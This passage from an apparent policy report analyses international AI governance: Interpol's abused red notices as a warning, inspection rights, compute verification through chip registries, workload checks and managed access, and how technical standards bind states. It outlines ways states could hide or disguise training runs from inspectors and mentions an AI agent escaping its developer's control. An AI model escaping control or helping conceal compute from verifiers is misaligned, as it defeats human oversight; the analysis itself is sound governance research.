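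4. Rivals who share an organisation keep working together when other ties break. The Standard's *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026), an editorial in a Hong Kong newspaper, makes this case for Interpol, the international police organisation. Police from more than 160 countries and territories met in Hong Kong in December 2026. The United States and its closest intelligence partners attended, although about a dozen Western governments had suspended extradition or legal assistance treaties with the city. But attendance does not show that members use the organisation honestly.

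There is some evidence on whether open membership dilutes safety. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI institutions and agreements by adding up each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. China's organisation, then still a proposal, scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, the network of national AI safety institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The bodies that leaned towards rights and safety were those that screened members for shared values.

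However, the score combines rights and safety, which need to be measured separately here. A Chinese government might want strict limits on dangerous models while rejecting any commitment on political rights. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether a body open to China could take safety seriously.

### Interpol's wanted notices

Interpol has 196 members and has long handled sensitive information about named people for both democracies and autocracies. A member can ask it to issue a red notice, which asks police in every other member state to find and arrest someone. A "diffusion" makes the same request to selected countries. Interpol's constitution forbids political activity, but Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that Interpol assumes national police bureaus act in good faith and does not investigate the facts behind their requests.

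In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 red notices were in circulation, fewer than a tenth of them public. Russia had the most in September 2024, with 4,817, and 21 of the 30 heaviest users were not democracies. A high count does not prove abuse, since JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that Peru came second with 4,457. Complaints are better evidence of abuse. Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026), an opposition group's summary of the leak, states that over ten years at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained and at least 400 got their notices or diffusions cancelled.

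In November 2025, the commission that hears these complaints told Interpol's members that it had received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024 and had found about 60 percent of the deletion cases in breach of the rules (McHenry and Kamara, 2025, *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). In some of those cases, the breach was only that a police bureau never answered. Among the harder cases, 65 percent of the files complied. People with strong cases and money for a lawyer are also more likely to complain, so the 60 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for notices in general.

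Interpol responded to the abuse by setting up a unit in 2016 to check notices before and after they are issued. In 2024 the unit found 2,462 files that broke the rules. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, headquarters had to approve every Russian request. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that headquarters blocked 14 requests between January and April 2024, including seven that targeted judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Interpol later relaxed these controls.

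Governments also moved to channels that Interpol watched less closely. Russia used Interpol's internal messaging system to ask Turkey about two of Vladimir Putin's opponents, and got detailed answers. Belarus reported the car of an opposition activist, Veronika Tsepkalo, as stolen, and police arrested her at the Albanian border. Nearly two months after this tactic became known, Interpol deleted 83 Belarusian vehicles from its database.

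The next reforms went partly in the wrong direction. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) describes rules that members adopted in November 2025. Headquarters must now tell the commission within 45 days whether it holds data on a complainant, which is an improvement on delays of up to six months. But the commission may read members' direct messages only if it learns of a possible violation or a recipient agrees. It must also wait for headquarters to finish any review of its own, which has no firm deadline. A person in a foreign jail could lose an extradition case in that time.

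Non-democratic members also help write Interpol's rules. WAM's *UAE chairs INTERPOL Committee on Governance meeting* (2026) notes that since April 2025 the United Arab Emirates has chaired the committee that reviews Interpol's constitution. Democracies sometimes misuse Interpol's notices too. Japan's notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson lasted 13 years before Interpol acknowledged its political elements.

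Governments could abuse an AI body in the same way if it kept records about people. A government might claim to be looking for an illegal training run, ask who is renting computing power under a certain name, and use the answer to locate an exiled programmer. Counting chips carries far less of this risk.

### Equal inspections in unequal societies

Reciprocity means that each side accepts the intrusion it demands of the other, but the same number of inspections can give two governments very different amounts of assurance. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the American think tank Heritage Foundation, argued that Moscow could check on the United States by following its media, public debates and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on the Soviet Union.

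Suppose a monthly inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden training run. In an open society, there is a separate 10 percent chance each month that a journalist, employee or court case will expose it. With these invented figures, a six-month run would be discovered about 86 percent of the time in the open society and 74 percent in the closed one. The closed society would need nine inspections instead of six to match the open one.

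Its government would probably call that discriminatory. It would also reveal more with each visit, because it has more left to reveal. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, recalls that the Soviet Union resisted an American demand for seven on-site inspections under a nuclear test ban.

A treaty could instead keep inspections equal and add sources of information that matter most where the press is not free. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that withstand state surveillance, and interviews with AI staff on neutral ground. These measures are inexpensive, but an engineer whose family remains at home takes a serious risk by talking. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states.

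National intelligence agencies can fill part of the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a small democracy without a large intelligence service would then have to trust what the US government says about China.

Some American critics think arms control puts the open side at a disadvantage anyway. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) warns that it will almost inevitably continue to disadvantage the United States unless a dedicated team challenges the negotiators' assumptions. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* counters that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements during the Cold War that benefited both. Hiring a team to challenge negotiators' assumptions seems sensible whichever view is right.

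### The right to refuse an inspector

A government can weaken inspections without breaking a treaty. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (published by the Federation of American Scientists), the agency needs a state's consent to each inspector. The state may object to an inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the agency's board.

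Iran has used this right several times. In 2010 it rejected two inspectors, saying their reporting was wrong, and Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010) mentions earlier rejections in January 2007. In September 2023 Iran removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency's head, Grossi, condemned the step as unprecedented but acknowledged that the agreement "formally permitted" it. *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, linked the removal to a move on the agency's board by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, so Iran had apparently punished inspectors for what their governments did.

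Shutting inspectors out altogether does more damage. Iran has not let any into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. A government whose declared sites have been attacked may also suspect that inspections help its enemies choose targets.

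Democracies will also want a right to refuse inspectors, for instance one with ties to Chinese intelligence. An AI treaty could let each member reject up to 10 percent of proposed inspectors without giving reasons, and require evidence for further rejections. Iran refused more than three times that share in 2023. The treaty should also forbid members from rejecting all inspectors of one nationality.

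### Middle powers

Countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer may fear dependence on the United States as much as on China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports that, as Weinberg describes, divided countries into three groups. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia could buy nothing, and most countries fell in between. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel objected that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies, and cited the reactions of Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule before it took effect, but its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models made no exception for allies.

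A club of democracies led by the United States would end this dependence only if its rules also bound the United States. A universal body might help, but a middle power's vote would matter there only if the voting thresholds let a group of such countries block a decision. Otherwise, the two largest members could decide matters between themselves.

Middle powers can also draft rules that rivals would not propose to each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends starting with restraints that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as a crisis line for when an automated military system raises an alert and a rule that a human must authorise any lethal force. The crisis line fits this description well, but the rule on lethal force fits less well because an army that drops human approval may react faster than one that keeps it. A limit on AI training doesn't fit at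 all, since whoever breaks it gains.

### Members that stop being democratic

A democracies-only body must also decide what to do when a member becomes less democratic. Expelling that member would end inspections there just when other countries had the most reason to worry about it. If the member were the United States, expulsion would also remove most of the body's leverage over chips and cloud computing.

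International bodies tend to be cautious about restricting important members. According to an internal Interpol memo of January 2025, Turkey's requests broke the rules more often than those of most countries, yet Disclose found that Interpol had not placed Turkey under its special controls. Penalties for specific conduct seem more workable than an annual test of whether each member is still a democracy. For example, any member that misused shared data, whether China, Turkey or the United States, could automatically lose access to it while inspections of its own sites continued.

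### Proposed safeguards

The most direct protection is to limit how data can be used. A treaty could restrict inspection data to checking compliance and forbid members to use it to trace, arrest or punish anyone for political reasons. Interpol already has such a rule, so enforcement matters more than wording. An independent reviewer should be able to read every channel, block data immediately while a complaint is pending, and publish figures for each country. Independent review matters even more if the body is immune from lawsuits in national courts. McHenry and Kamara linked Interpol's immunity to the commission's ability to provide an effective remedy.

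The body should vet its own staff for ties to intelligence services and AI companies. Mixed-nationality teams would make it harder for one government to control their reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international judge whom the host country has accepted should approve searches of property and computers. The host could stall by rejecting every candidate, so the treaty would need to provide for a default choice.

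Loose forms of tiered membership already exist. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an outer group of countries that support the aims of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI without belonging to the G7. China would be very unlikely to accept a place in the outer tier of a body that inspected it. It might accept full membership in a group that counted chips, while democracies tested one another's unreleased models in a separate group. Dividing membership by function would also expose fewer secrets to inspectors from rival states.

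The last safeguard is to share only functions where the members' interests coincide. Interpol's members voted 114 to 0, with three abstentions, to make permanent a new notice for tracing criminal assets, according to The Standard. Nearly every government wants stolen money back, though some may use the notice against exiles' bank accounts. The United States and China could both gain from a prompt warning that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control, but their interests overlap much less on who should build the most capable model first.

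## Verifying the use of computing power

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether other governments limit theirs. Verifying how computing power is used could show this, at least for models that take a great deal of it to train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that companies used their declared chips as they claimed, and they have to look for undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres.

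A treaty could require its members to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations in advance and let inspectors monitor it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses a similar agreement between the United States and China as its test case. Each side could still train what it liked, but the other would have some warning. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign. If the members later agreed on a ban, the inspectors would do much the same work.

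### How many chips a large run needs

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that 40 percent of this capacity does useful work. One chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That means 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 10,000 chips for 290 days. A 100-day run would need about 39,000 chips if only 30 percent of the capacity did useful work, and 23,000 if 50 percent did. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

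As a rough comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is an older chip with roughly a third of the H100's power. On the same assumptions, that cluster would have needed almost a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster of 29,000 H100s draws about 29 megawatts, which makes it fairly easy to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, because their cooling plants are unusually large for such small buildings. A one-megawatt site is harder to identify because it has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones.

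These results assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A developer could also split a training run across several smaller sites. Start-ups have trained fairly small models this way over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether the method would work for frontier models.

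Lower thresholds are much harder to police. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. A hundred chips with their cooling fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

### Declarations, registries and inspections

Members would begin by declaring their chips and data centres. National authorities could collect this information from companies and punish false reports. The international body would only need the right to receive the declarations in a common format and to ask about gaps. The duty to declare would have to extend well beyond the best-known AI labs, because Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Other companies, cloud customers, universities and governments use the rest.

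A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as a near-term method, meaning they need engineering work but no new science. New chips are fairly easy to track because few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could compare these firms' output with what members declare.

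Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify many of the others but leave about a million unaccounted for. Three percent of that million would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Most of a chip registry could stay under national control. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported AI chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it by a wide margin and that the Senate put a companion version into its annual defence bill. To track a chip, a server at a known location could send it a coded challenge. Because no signal travels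 faster than light, the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. A few dozen servers might be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The US government could keep the exact locations to itself and give an international body only the totals for each site, provided that the body could audit a sample.

Inspectors can check an operator's declared chips by examining a random sample. If an operator declares 30,000 chips but has secretly moved 5 percent of them elsewhere, checking 60 randomly chosen serial numbers will reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors could do this today if they had a right of entry. National officials could obtain any necessary warrant, escort the inspectors and deal with an operator who refused.

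### Checking what the chips are doing

A correct count of chips shows how much computing a site can do but not what the operator used it for. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and inspectors could begin with these records. But each company sees only its own customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

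Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by type of work so that auditors can check it. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That error would still leave a large company enough computing power for a secret training run. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to an estimate quoted in Transformer. Six percent of them is 30,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over three months.

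Inspectors would therefore want measurements that do not depend on the company's own records. Researchers are working on several kinds:

- Electrical signals. Training and answering users' questions draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that flows into each chip to check what an operator has declared, with recordings that include training hidden inside ordinary service to users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also works from physical signals.
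- Network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster in a way that both sides could trust. It deliberately leaves the question of which work to allow to others.
- Repeating the work. A developer saves copies of a model during training, together with a record of the data used. Inspectors take two successive copies, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. Nobody has yet proved this secure against deliberate fraud.
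- Meters built into chips. These would count operations directly. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that determined states will be able to defeat the chip-based methods and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

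AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for better devices. Under what it calls whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computer use. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic. It suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would allow them to reopen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

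These views are compatible. With today's methods, governments can verify a limit on training if they accept either very intrusive inspections or a great many idle chips. Better instruments would reduce the need for both, which is a good reason to fund research on them before anyone negotiates a treaty.

### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check a specific fact under agreed limits that protect other secrets. The usual model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state undergoing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose at random which rooms to enter. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

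At an AI data centre, a visit might proceed as follows:

1. The inspectors state what they want to know, for example whether the 5,000 chips in one hall trained a model last month.
2. The operator covers other customers' equipment and removes documents that have nothing to do with the question.
3. The inspectors pick racks at random, compare serial numbers with the registry and read power meters that they sealed on an earlier visit.
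4. A computer that both sides have examined compares the hall's records with the declaration. It reports only whether they match.
5. The operator checks what the inspectors are taking away. The detailed records stay at the site under seal in case of a dispute.

War on the Rocks calls the underlying requirement "filterability". The inspected side should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore everything else. No one has yet proven that this is possible against a hostile state.

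Even a series of simple answers can reveal sensitive information. Frequent reports might reveal how often a lab runs large experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images and job advertisements, and analyse them again years later with better AI. An inspectorate should therefore report no more often than the limit requires, and round its figures.

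A recent review inside Anthropic illustrates the trade-off between protecting company secrets and letting others check the findings. The company gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, internal data on unreleased models and access to its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company had redacted a lot of the report. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster. An international inspectorate could accept redactions in its published reports, but could not let the inspected company decide which evidence inspectors see.

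AI Frontiers plays down the loss of trade secrets, arguing that employees change jobs, labs are vulnerable to hacking, and a determined state can probably steal what it wants anyway. This may be true of many labs today, but it is a poor reason to hand over everything, because theft is slow and incomplete and a company can improve its security. The argument better supports managed access, which would probably reveal less than a competent spy could already find out.

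Military sites are harder to verify. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and weapons researchers, so an inspector checking for a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body use different methods at sites that are sensitive for national security. Governments will be tempted to exempt such sites, but one exempt site with 30,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 100 days. A cap of 3,000 exempt chips per country, for example, would lengthen the same run to more than two and a half years.

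### False alarms and the finding of a breach

Any method sensitive enough to catch cheating will also flag some honest operators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Suppose a treaty covers 800 of them, an automated test checks each one every month, and 10 of these 9,600 yearly checks coincide with a forbidden run.

Suppose also that the test misses 5 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will then catch nine or ten of the real cases and raise about 480 false alarms, so roughly 98 percent of its alarms will be false. The 5 percent figure is a guess. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them, but it found no published false-alarm rate for detection based on power use.

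Inspectors would have to follow up more than one alarm a day. If their visits cleared 99 percent of the compliant sites and confirmed 95 percent of the real violations, they would end up accusing about five compliant sites and nine violating ones, so more than a third of their accusations would be wrong.

This is the main reason to separate finding facts from judging whether a state has broken the treaty. If every alarm counted as a breach, the inspectorate would accuse honest members hundreds of times a year. More likely, its staff would learn to keep quiet about doubtful cases, because each report could cause an international crisis. Inspectors can report uncertain evidence candidly if someone else decides whether it shows a breach.

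That decision is also not purely technical. In early 1963 Moscow was offering three yearly inspections under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI treaty should settle as much of this as possible in advance by defining a significant breach and the standard of proof.

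A small panel of judges and engineers, separate from the inspectorate, could then apply the definition under a short deadline. Governments would still choose the consequences but could not overrule the panel on whether a breach had occurred. A member's right to suspend its own limits should depend on the panel's ruling.

The table shows how little of the process has to be international.

| Step | Authority the body needs | What can stay national |
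|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Receive reports in a common format and ask about gaps | Collecting data from companies and punishing false reports |
| Registry | Compare national totals and audit a sample | Exact locations and owners' names |
| Inspection | Enter declared sites routinely, and other sites on suspicion | Warrants, escorts and enforcement of entry |
| Checks on workloads | Install agreed instruments and have parts of a run repeated | Storage of models, data and code |
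| Finding of fact | Report the evidence and its uncertainty without government editing | Intelligence, which members may share if they wish |
| Judgement of compliance | Rule, through a separate panel, on whether the facts amount to a breach | The accused state's defence |
| Consequence | Suspend the benefits of membership | Trade restrictions, prosecutions and orders to companies |

### A threshold that loses its meaning

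A limit of 10²⁶ operations is meant to catch models with certain capabilities, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks and estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model equivalent to one that needs 10²⁶ operations when a treaty takes effect will become much cheaper to train:

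| Years after the treaty takes effect | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 4.8 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.1 MW |

After one year, a developer could train the same model while staying far below the threshold. After about seven months, the cluster would already draw less than the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably spot.

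The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The range is wide largely because they had only three families of Meta's Llama models from which to estimate how much extra compute helps. At the upper end, the equivalent run would need only 2 × 10²⁴ operations after one year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put them at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year, but the paper finds that they could be only 20-fold at very small scales. It attributes most of the measured gains to a single change, the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Efficiency may therefore improve in jumps, and a treaty that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year could be too strict for several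 years and then suddenly far too lax.

Someone must therefore have the power to revise the threshold, so compute verification involves delegating rulemaking as well as the monitoring authority that inspectors need. Legislatures could, for example, let a council lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to a floor of 10²³. If the council cut it by a factor of six each year, it would reach the floor in just under four years, and the legislatures would have to vote again to lower it further.

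A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. After a few years, a council probably could not keep the threshold both relevant and easy to check, because keeping it relevant would mean lowering it. At 10²³ operations, inspectors would have to search universities and ordinary offices for about 30 chips. Few democracies should accept such a search, and it probably would not work.

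### Whether compute still predicts danger

Inspectors who checked only training runs above the threshold in this example would have missed most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

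OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure for limiting the pace of development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3.

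Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure useful but makes a similar objection. He adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because companies divide up text in different ways. Kaplan prefers a combination of methods, including capability tests after training and outside auditors based at the company.

The strongest objection to compute verification is that an international inspectorate could do its job perfectly and still miss a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. A treaty can partly address this by counting all stages of training, as MIRI's draft does with a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. It cannot do much about a small developer who copies the methods of a large one.

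Compute remains useful as a warning sign. Better methods make both small and large runs more capable, so the most capable model at any given time may still come from a developer with a great many chips. If a developer declared that it was about to use 30,000 chips, governments would know where to look more closely, but they should not take the declaration as reassurance about everyone else.

### The case for an international inspectorate

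Verification is in some ways the safety function best suited to delegation. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's assurance that its companies were keeping to a limit. The facts in dispute are fairly narrow, such as how many chips a site contains, and an inspectorate can establish them without deciding what any company may sell.

Rivals can also inspect each other directly. AI Frontiers notes that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. The two governments may trust their own inspectors more than any international official, and this arrangement needs no permanent international body.

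An international inspectorate is more valuable to other countries than to the United States and China. Norway and Kenya could not send their own teams to California or Shenzhen, and under a bilateral treaty they would have to rely on what the two powers chose to publish. Countries that host large data centres for foreign companies would also have to let inspectors in, and may prefer an organisation in which they have a vote. If the United States and China insist on inspecting each other themselves, a joint secretariat could still receive the results and inspect sites in other countries. This would delegate less and perhaps be a more realistic start.

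A constitutional democracy could reasonably delegate compute verification under the following conditions:

- The treaty lists the facts that inspectors may establish: the number and location of chips, how much computing they did, and whether it was training. The list does not extend to a model's contents or abilities.
- Routine visits take place more often than a forbidden run could finish, which means at least monthly if such a run takes 100 days. The same rules apply to every member, and stopping a visit takes a large majority of the council.
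- No one declares a breach on the strength of an automated test alone. New instruments first undergo trials at companies that volunteer, with experts from several countries trying to deceive them and the error rates made public.
- The council reviews the threshold at least every six months and publishes the evidence for any change. Its power to lower the threshold ends at the size of cluster that inspectors can no longer find with reasonable confidence, even if smaller runs have become dangerous by then.
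- An auditor who does not report to the head of the inspectorate checks what inspectors have copied and kept. An inspectorate that collects more than its mandate allows loses access to that type of data until the members vote to restore it.

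## Setting standards for frontier models and testing them

Evaluators have to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, because inspectors can't tell that by counting chips. Someone first has to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough. An international body could write these standards, do the testing, or both. With standards, how much authority a democracy gives up depends more on how they become binding on companies than on who writes them.

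### How an international standard reaches a company

Advice is the weakest route, because evaluators can ignore it without breaking any law. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national AI institutes, completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Australian government then published it as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for evaluators who work for governments and businesses.

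In aviation, national regulators adopt international standards. A council of 36 states at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, approves the standards by a two-thirds vote, and ICAO issues them as annexes to the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). Each state then writes them into its own rules or declines to. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that a state whose rules differ must notify the agency immediately, or within 60 days if a standard has been amended. ICAO also asks states to classify each difference, for instance as more exacting than the standard.

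The agency passes these notices on to every other member. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, points out that other states need not recognise the certificates and licences of a country whose safety rules fall below the standard. Some governments go further. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet ICAO standards. Mexico kept its legal freedom, but its airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

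Adoption can also involve a political check. The European Union requires listed companies to use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board, the private body in London, but no new standard applies until the EU endorses it. Experts advise the European Commission, a committee of member governments votes, and the European Parliament and the governments then have three months to object. One criterion is whether the standard serves the "European public good". In 2004 the EU left out parts of a standard on financial instruments after banks and supervisors objected. It has rarely done this, because companies adopt common standards so that investors can compare accounts across countries. Endorsement also gives an industry a second chance to lobby, as banks did in 2004.

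Under tacit acceptance, a government must object to avoid being bound by an amendment. Shipping treaties used to require, for example, two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) says led to long delays. Since the 1970s, technical amendments to its main treaties have taken effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Parties to the ship safety treaty normally have two years to object, and never less than one, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends. It fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it binds every party except those that objected, according to the treaty text on i-law. Changes to the treaty's articles bind only the states that expressly accept them. A duty to report containers lost at sea took effect on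 1 January 2026, according to the IMO.

This procedure is quick for shipping but slow for AI, because it takes at least 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, it would fall about fifteenfold in that time. An AI treaty would need a much shorter period, but that would give parliaments less time to notice what their governments were accepting, since a ministry can commit the country by doing nothing. Dutch law has a good answer. The Dutch parliament can also approve some treaties without a vote, but a fifth of the members of either chamber can demand one within 30 days.

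The right to object causes a different problem. When a small shipping nation opts out of a rule, most of the world's ships still follow it, but most of the leading AI models would be exempt from a testing standard if the United States opted out.

A standard can also bind companies directly, without any national statute. The EU's AI Act works this way.

| Route | Example | If a government does nothing | How it can refuse |
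|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI network's testing guidance | No legal effect | It has nothing to refuse |
| Adoption by a national regulator | Aviation annexes | It breaks its duty to comply or report a difference | It notifies a difference |
| Adoption after a political check | Accounting standards in the EU | The standard does not apply | Governments or the European Parliament vote it down |
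| Tacit acceptance | Ship safety rules | The rule binds the state | It objects before the deadline |
| Direct binding force | The EU's AI Act | The rule binds companies anyway | It challenges the rule in court or wins a majority to change it |

These routes describe duties between states as well as duties on companies, and one can exist without the other. A testing standard that the United States had tacitly accepted would probably not be enforceable against an American developer without a statute, as the methyl bromide case suggests.

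### The Financial Action Task Force

Governments rewrite their banking laws to satisfy the FATF, even though it has no treaty or inspectors. Experts from other countries review whether a state's laws and regulators stop money laundering. States with serious gaps go on a "grey list" while they fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black list". Members must scrutinise transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. Trager explains that banks often go further and stop doing business there, because a bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Dropping a whole country may therefore be the safest choice.

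Researchers have measured some of the effects of FATF listing. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF standard. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016), which studied bank payment messages, found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 percent fewer payments. Countries often have other troubles when they are listed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these studies measures whether criminals laundered less money.

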